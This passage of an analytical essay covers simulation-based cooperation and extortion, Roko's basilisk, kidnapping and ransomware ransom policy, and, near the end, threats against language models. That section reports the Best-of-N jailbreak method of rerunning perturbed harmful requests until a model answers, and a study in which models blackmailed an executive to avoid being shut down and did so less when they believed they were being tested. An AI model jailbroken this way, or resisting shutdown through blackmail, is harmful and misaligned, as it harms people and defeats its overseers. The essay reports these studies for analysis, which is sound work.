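If both sides can simulate each other, this may help them build trust. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two AIs that must each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Before they choose, a machine shows them a simulation of themselves playing the game.

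A single simulation gives the agents no reason to cooperate. Agents who have watched one know that they are real, and a real agent earns more by defecting, whatever the simulation showed. In the full version, the simulated agents therefore also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. Each time the machine is about to start a simulation, there is a 1% chance that it doesn't, which ends the chain after an average of 99 simulations. The last pair act without seeing a simulation. The pair one level up watch them and then act, and so on up to the real pair. The agents cannot tell whether they are real, and they care only about what the real pair earn.

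Suppose both agents defect if they have seen anyone defect, and otherwise cooperate. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. If she is real, defecting earns her $15. If she isn't, every pair above her sees the defection and defects too, so her real counterpart gets $1. On average, defecting is worth 0.01 × $15 + 0.99 × $1 = $1.14, and cooperating is worth $10, so she cooperates. Most of the rival theories in the Sleeping Beauty dispute give her the same 1% chance of being real, because each agent knows how many simulations she has watched and at most one pair can have watched that number.

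Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. People who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating, and the machine creates the same incentive for agents who meet only once. This incentive doesn't depend on fear of torture. Even an agent that cares only about the real world, and so would be unaffected by Elga's letter, has a reason to cooperate here.

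The same reasoning makes extortion possible. One agent could insist on defecting whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, require the other to cooperate even then, and punish disobedience by defecting from then on. The victim would earn about $9 on average and the extortionist about $10.50. The victim accepts this because punishment would leave him with $1. A greedier agent could make him cooperate alone eight times out of ten, and he would still earn about $2 by obeying. In general, if the chance of another simulation is high enough, almost any division can be stable as long as each side gets more than the minimum the other could force on it. The equivalence therefore doesn't determine whether the treasurer will end up with a fair arrangement or a cruel one.

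Kovarik and colleagues expect the machine to improve matters in practice, because people would have to agree to let it simulate their agents and would do so only if they expected to gain. A thief with a stolen file can run simulations without anyone's agreement. The treasurer has no copy of the thief to simulate, so she lacks the reassurance the machine would provide.

Cooperation can also collapse if the number of simulations has a known limit. If there can be at most three, an agent who has watched three knows that she is real and defects. An agent who has watched two then knows that any pair simulating her will defect whatever she does, so she defects too. The same reasoning leads agents who have watched fewer to defect.

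The simulations must also be indistinguishable from reality. Kovarik and colleagues consider two donors who each send a trusted person a simple program that decides how much to give. They are confident that the simulations can meet this requirement here, because the programs see only a list of numbers. If the programs had to donate from real bank accounts, somebody would have to build convincing imitations of the banks.

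### Roko's basilisk

Some threats would be carried out only after it was too late to change the victim's behaviour. In July 2010 Roko, a user of the blog LessWrong, suggested that a future AI, though otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of this punishment was supposed to make people give more. The idea became known as a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing about it supposedly put a person in danger. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko was arguing against building such an AI, and that other users generally rejected his reasoning. Yudkowsky, the blog's founder, banned the subject for several years, which made it famous.

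The obvious objection is that punishing people would use up resources and change nothing, because by the time the AI exists they have either given their money or not. *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's own account of the affair, explains why this objection may not hold for an AI that doesn't reason causally. Suppose Alice can read the code of Bob, a program that somebody will run after her death, and sees that he will do things she hates unless she leaves him money. Her decision then depends on what kind of program Bob is. Bob might carry out the threat because someone who predicted him correctly has already responded to his policy, which is much the same reason that a functional reasoner refuses blackmail after it arrives.

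Yudkowsky replied that no living person knows a future AI in nearly as much detail as Alice knows Bob. The AI would do best if people believed in the punishment without it using resources to carry it out. Alice could also resolve to ignore such threats, in which case Bob would gain nothing by making them. The lack of detailed knowledge seems decisive, because if people can't tell an AI that will punish them from one that won't, their behavior can't depend on which of the two eventually exists, so neither AI gains anything by punishing them. The treasurer's attacker doesn't have this problem, because he can write to her and let her talk to the copy.

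### Punishment by others

Yudkowsky also suggested that a friendly AI could undo whatever blackmailers had achieved, removing their motive. Banks and courts could do something similar by reversing payments. If they recovered 99% of the money, the attacker's expected gain would fall from $1 million to $10,000, and the treasurer could yield about 1.1% of the time, rather than 0.011%, before threats became profitable.

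The law can also raise his costs. If each threat carries a chance *d* of a penalty *F*, a threat pays only when

*qG* > *k* + (1 − *q*)*e* + *dF*.

The table shows how large the penalty has to be, using the same figures as before.

| Chance that the victim yields | Expected penalty needed per threat | Penalty needed if the police catch one attacker in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $10 million |
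| 10% | $99,900 | $1 million |
| 1% | $9,900 | $99,000 |
| 0.1% | $890 | $8,900 |

A large enough penalty can deter an attacker even if his victims always pay, but it can be much smaller if most of them refuse. Few attackers could pay the larger fines, so prison would have to make up the difference. The courts would also have to punish each threat separately. Otherwise, an attacker who sends 10,000 threats and expects a single sentence risks very little punishment for each one.

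Punishment can also deter attackers whom refusal can't. The man who enjoys torture gains $50 by torturing a copy without sending a threat, so an expected penalty of more than $50 is enough to stop him. A penalty can also deter someone who plans to lock himself out of a program, but only before he does so. After that, only seizing the machine will help.

The treasurer doesn't have to be brave for this to work, because she can pay the attacker to spare the copy and then report him. He can't learn what a court will do by testing her copies, unless the prosecutors and judges are also emulations and he has stolen their files. A court can also carry out its threats more easily than she can, since officials punish criminals routinely and no copy of theirs suffers for it.

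Without an effective court, several companies could agree to hunt down anyone who threatens any of them. But after an attack, the companies that weren't targeted would save money by not helping, so the group would do better to have every member pay into a common fund beforehand.

Armstrong's boxed AI is unusually easy to punish because its keeper can switch it off. If any of its goals require it to keep running, threatening him puts them at risk, which makes *k* very large. An AI that could predict him well enough to copy him would also know whether he was likely to switch it off, and might do better to ask for what it wants without threatening him.

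It is much harder to punish a thief who runs copies on a private machine in another country and deletes them afterwards. If the police caught one attacker in 10,000 rather than one in ten, the penalty needed to deter them from threatening people who yield 1% of the time would rise from $99,000 to about $99 million. No court could collect that from an ordinary criminal, so governments would probably deter more attackers by getting better at finding the machines than by raising the penalty.

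## Evidence from ransoms and from AI agents under threat

Nobody has ever threatened to torture copies of a conscious digital mind, so nobody knows how people would respond or whether refusing would deter attackers. The nearest evidence comes from political kidnappings, ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment) and experiments on language models. Each differs from the treasurer's case in ways that affect how much she can learn from it.

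| Case | Can the attacker learn the victim's policy first? | Cost of a threat | Attempts on one victim | Do victims act as one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political kidnapping | Only from public statements, which may be false | High | Usually one | No |
| Ransomware | Rarely | Low | A few | No, except under a legal ban |
| Language models | Yes, by testing | Almost nothing | Thousands | Yes, if they are runs of one model |
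| A stolen copy of a mind | Yes, by testing | Low | Thousands | Copies of one person do, different people don't |

### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the gunmen killed both diplomats and a Belgian official. The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorist kidnappers ever since.

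Jenkins (2018) found little if any evidence that the U.S. policy of refusing concessions has protected Americans, in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation. The database he used lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. It also lists 149 of British citizens, whose government refuses concessions too, and 143 of French citizens and 108 of German citizens, whose governments reportedly pay. These totals can't establish whether the policy deters kidnappings, because Americans may travel more or attract more hostility, and kidnappers might have taken even more of them if the U.S. government had paid.

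Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used a statistical model that looks for shifts in the rate of kidnapping to estimate what would have happened without concessions. They applied it to three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions. They estimated that concessions to kidnappers led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. They claim only that refusing prevents an increase, not that it stops kidnappings.

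New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It used a database of 1,185 Westerners taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. France, which has often paid ransoms, had 143 citizens taken, while Britain, which has a similar population and refuses to pay, had 137. A 2015 study for West Point by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins summarises, also found little evidence that jihadists choose victims by nationality.

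The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Brandt and colleagues looked at how kidnapping rates changed after concessions, whereas the other two compared countries. If a ransom encourages a gang to seize more people but the gang takes whoever is nearest, kidnappings will rise after the payment, yet citizens of countries that refuse to pay will be no safer than anyone else. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility. This doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because Brandt and colleagues credit the American and British governments with protecting their own citizens, which requires captors to know whom they are taking. Jenkins doubts that captors usually know. He also notes that many victims after 2001 were in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

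The policies also differ less in practice than on paper. Jenkins reports a count by Brandt and colleagues in which kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans between 2001 and 2013, and in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of ten countries that reportedly pay. Families, employers and other governments often pay when Washington won't, and nobody has data on a country whose citizens are never ransomed by anyone. A gang that can make a profit by succeeding about one time in ten has no reason to be deterred by either rate.

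Secret deals make a government's refusal to bargain harder to believe. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help freeing American hostages in Lebanon. As the arms arrived, the captors released some hostages and seized others, so they still had hostages to trade. Jenkins adds that some terrorists assume a successful rescue is a cover story for a ransom.

Other kidnappers, like the attacker who enjoys torture, gain from the act itself, even if they win no concession. They may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill someone and blame a stubborn government. Uruguay's government refused to bargain with urban guerrillas in the early 1970s, and they went on kidnapping people, often without making any demand.

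Hostages are much more likely to be killed when their government refuses to pay. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. If captors took 100 hostages from a country that refuses, they would kill 47 at the American rate. If paying would have led them to take 87% more, the top of Brandt and colleagues' range, they would have taken 187 and killed about 22 at the 12% rate. If the whole gap in death rates came from the policy, refusing would have to prevent about three quarters of kidnappings before fewer of the country's own hostages died.

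That calculation makes the policy look worse than it is, because jihadists' hatred of the United States explains part of the gap and ransoms pay for attacks on other people. But France had many of the same enemies, and jihadists released far more of its citizens. New America also blames an increase in French deaths on the government's decision in 2010 to pay less often and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in its database came after that change, though some resulted from the rescue attempts.

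When one group of victims refuses kidnappers' demands, the kidnappers can also turn to another. After Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas targeted companies, which paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. According to Jenkins, kidnappings there ended only when the military regime destroyed the guerrilla groups through brutal repression. In his view, what happens to kidnappers matters more than any policy on concessions, because kidnapping declines where the police routinely catch them. That supports the case for punishing those who threaten copies.

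Unlike these kidnappers, the treasurer's attacker knows whom he is threatening and can test her policy, so her own firmness is more likely to help her than it was to help an American in Syria. The kidnapping evidence applies more closely to an attacker who steals files in bulk and sends everyone the same threat without testing anyone.

### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs can attack thousands of organisations a year, which makes their business more like that of someone who threatens copies. Some gangs encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. A growing number only steal data and demand money not to publish it. These gangs keep the data, and the victim can't check what happens to it, as with a stolen mind.

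Most estimates suggest that fewer victims now pay. Among victims helped by Veeam's subsidiary Coveware, the share that paid fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). When gangs had only stolen data, 15% of victims paid, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Both rates rose slightly in the following quarter. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports a much steeper fall, from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

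Not every source agrees. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) says that the share of victims who paid rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy S-RM. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, about the same as in earlier years. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because victims can test a decryption key immediately but get only a promise when they pay for deletion. Veeam also acknowledges that Coveware's cases aren't a representative sample.

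Figures based on public statements probably understate how many ransomware victims pay. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,748 attacks since 2018 in which the victim's decision became public. Of those victims, 244 had paid, and in the first eight months of 2026 the share was just under 9%. But victims who pay to keep an attack quiet have good reason not to announce it. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that a gang's leaked internal chats identified several victims who had paid for silence.

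Attacks have increased while payment rates have fallen. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that ransomware groups listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, a quarterly record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) counts 2,627 claimed attacks, 61% more than a year earlier. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate, and victims had confirmed only 247 of these attacks.

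Gangs name victims mainly to pressure those who haven't paid, so more refusals could make the lists longer even if the number of attacks stayed the same. But this can explain little of the recent rise. Among Coveware's cases, 77% of victims refused to pay in the third quarter of 2025. If as many as 81% refused a year later, that would lengthen the lists by only about 5%.

A refusal rate of 80% is clearly not enough to end the ransom business, because threats are cheap to make. The average payment in Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million. If one victim in five pays that much, an attack brings in $200,000 on average, and a gang that spends $10,000 on each attack breaks even when only one victim in a hundred pays. Many payments are much smaller, though, and Chainalysis puts the median for 2025 at nearly $60,000. Gangs have also raised their prices. Chainalysis estimates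 that they took about $820 million in 2025, only about 8% less than in 2024, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*.

Refusing to pay may still have an effect. Gangs might attack more victims because each one is worth less, and there might be even more attacks if everyone paid. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), a researcher at Nord Security says that one group can now hit many victims with far less effort by stealing data without encrypting it. His company also thinks that police action against several large gangs held attacks down in 2025 and that the market has since recovered.

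A decision never to pay gives an organisation little protection, because most gangs don't know about it. The security firm Check Point found that gangs mostly choose victims because they are easy to break into, Help Net Security reports. By the time a gang learns that a victim won't pay, it has already done most of the work, and publishing the data takes almost no extra effort. After the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused a demand for $12.3 million in July 2026, the gang leaked 201 gigabytes of its data. Berlin's state government also refused, and another gang published more than five terabytes. The treasurer should likewise expect an attacker who can torture with little effort to carry out his threat, unless he tests her first and believes the result.

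Victims seem to have learned that paying a thief who keeps the file achieves little. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete from victims who had paid. The South African company MIP Holdings paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data in 2026, and the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its website to extort them as well. Coveware says victims are increasingly aware of such outcomes, and that the low payment rate for stolen data shows this most clearly. This is the best real evidence that people can come to refuse simply because the attacker cannot prove he will keep his word. But refusals also give attackers a reason to change methods. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler attacks with more predictable results, and a person who threatens copies might likewise look for a harm that his victims find harder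 to ignore.

### Laws against paying

A legal ban on paying ransoms is an attempt to make many victims refuse together. In 2021 North Carolina became the first American state to adopt one for ransomware, and Florida followed in 2022. According to StateScoop, North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida's exempts educational institutions but requires agencies to report attacks within 12 hours. North Carolina also forbids public bodies to communicate with the attackers. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, North Carolina's chief risk officer says that payment encourages more attacks and that the law takes the decision "off the table".

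There is no good evidence that either law has reduced attacks, and several researchers told Government Technology that bans won't. Gangs look for weak networks all over the world and are unlikely to check a state's laws first. They also have little reason to avoid public bodies, since 72% of the state and local government organisations in Sophos' survey paid, the highest share of any sector. A ban might work better if it covered most of the victims a gang could reach. Italy and Colombia once outlawed kidnapping ransoms altogether, but Jenkins saw little effect and warns that such laws may just lead people to negotiate in secret.

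In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require other victims to notify it before they pay. A national ban is easier for attackers to notice than one state's law. But if it works, gangs may turn to private companies, as Argentina's guerrillas did.

A ban helps the treasurer mainly by taking the choice away from her. If her company can't legally pay and its bank enforces the ban, the attacker can test a thousand messages on her copies and still not find one that gets him the money. A ban that relied on her obeying it would be weaker, because she might break the law to save a copy from torture.

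### Threatening language models

Anyone can already threaten a language model, reset it and threaten it again. In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you – but will you care?* (2025) by adding threats or offers of a tip to difficult test questions. Neither generally affected scores significantly. Changing the wording could help or hurt considerably on individual questions, but it was hard to predict which.

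This experiment measured whether threats make a model try harder, not whether they make it give up something it wants to protect. The variation between questions is more relevant to the treasurer, because a threat that makes no difference on average may still work with a particular wording.

Hughes, Price and colleagues showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) how well a rerun attack can work on real AI models, though they didn't use threats. They took harmful requests that models are trained to refuse, made random changes such as shuffling letters or altering capitals, and kept trying until a model answered. With up to 10,000 variations per request, they got harmful answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both, and a shuffled sentence would probably not persuade a human mind.

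A threatened model may also fight back. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The executive made no demand that the models could accept or refuse, and the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being replaced.

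In the same study, when Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so something else may have caused the difference. If the beliefs did cause it, an attacker who tests threats on copies can't assume that a copy that suspects it is in a simulation will behave like an original that doesn't.

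*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), by Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, asks models about situations in which someone has predicted the agent's choice or the agent faces a similar reasoner. Models differed considerably in their answers, and the more capable ones tended to favour evidential decision theory. An agent that followed that theory would pay in both of the blackmail cases described earlier. But a model that endorses a theory when answering a puzzle may not act on it when threatened. In the surrogate-goal experiment, even strong models often gave in to threats that would have done no harm.

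Of the victims in these cases, only language models can act together without a law or an agreement. If a developer trains a model to refuse threats, every run of it starts with the same training, and attackers can confirm this by testing. But every run also has the same weaknesses.
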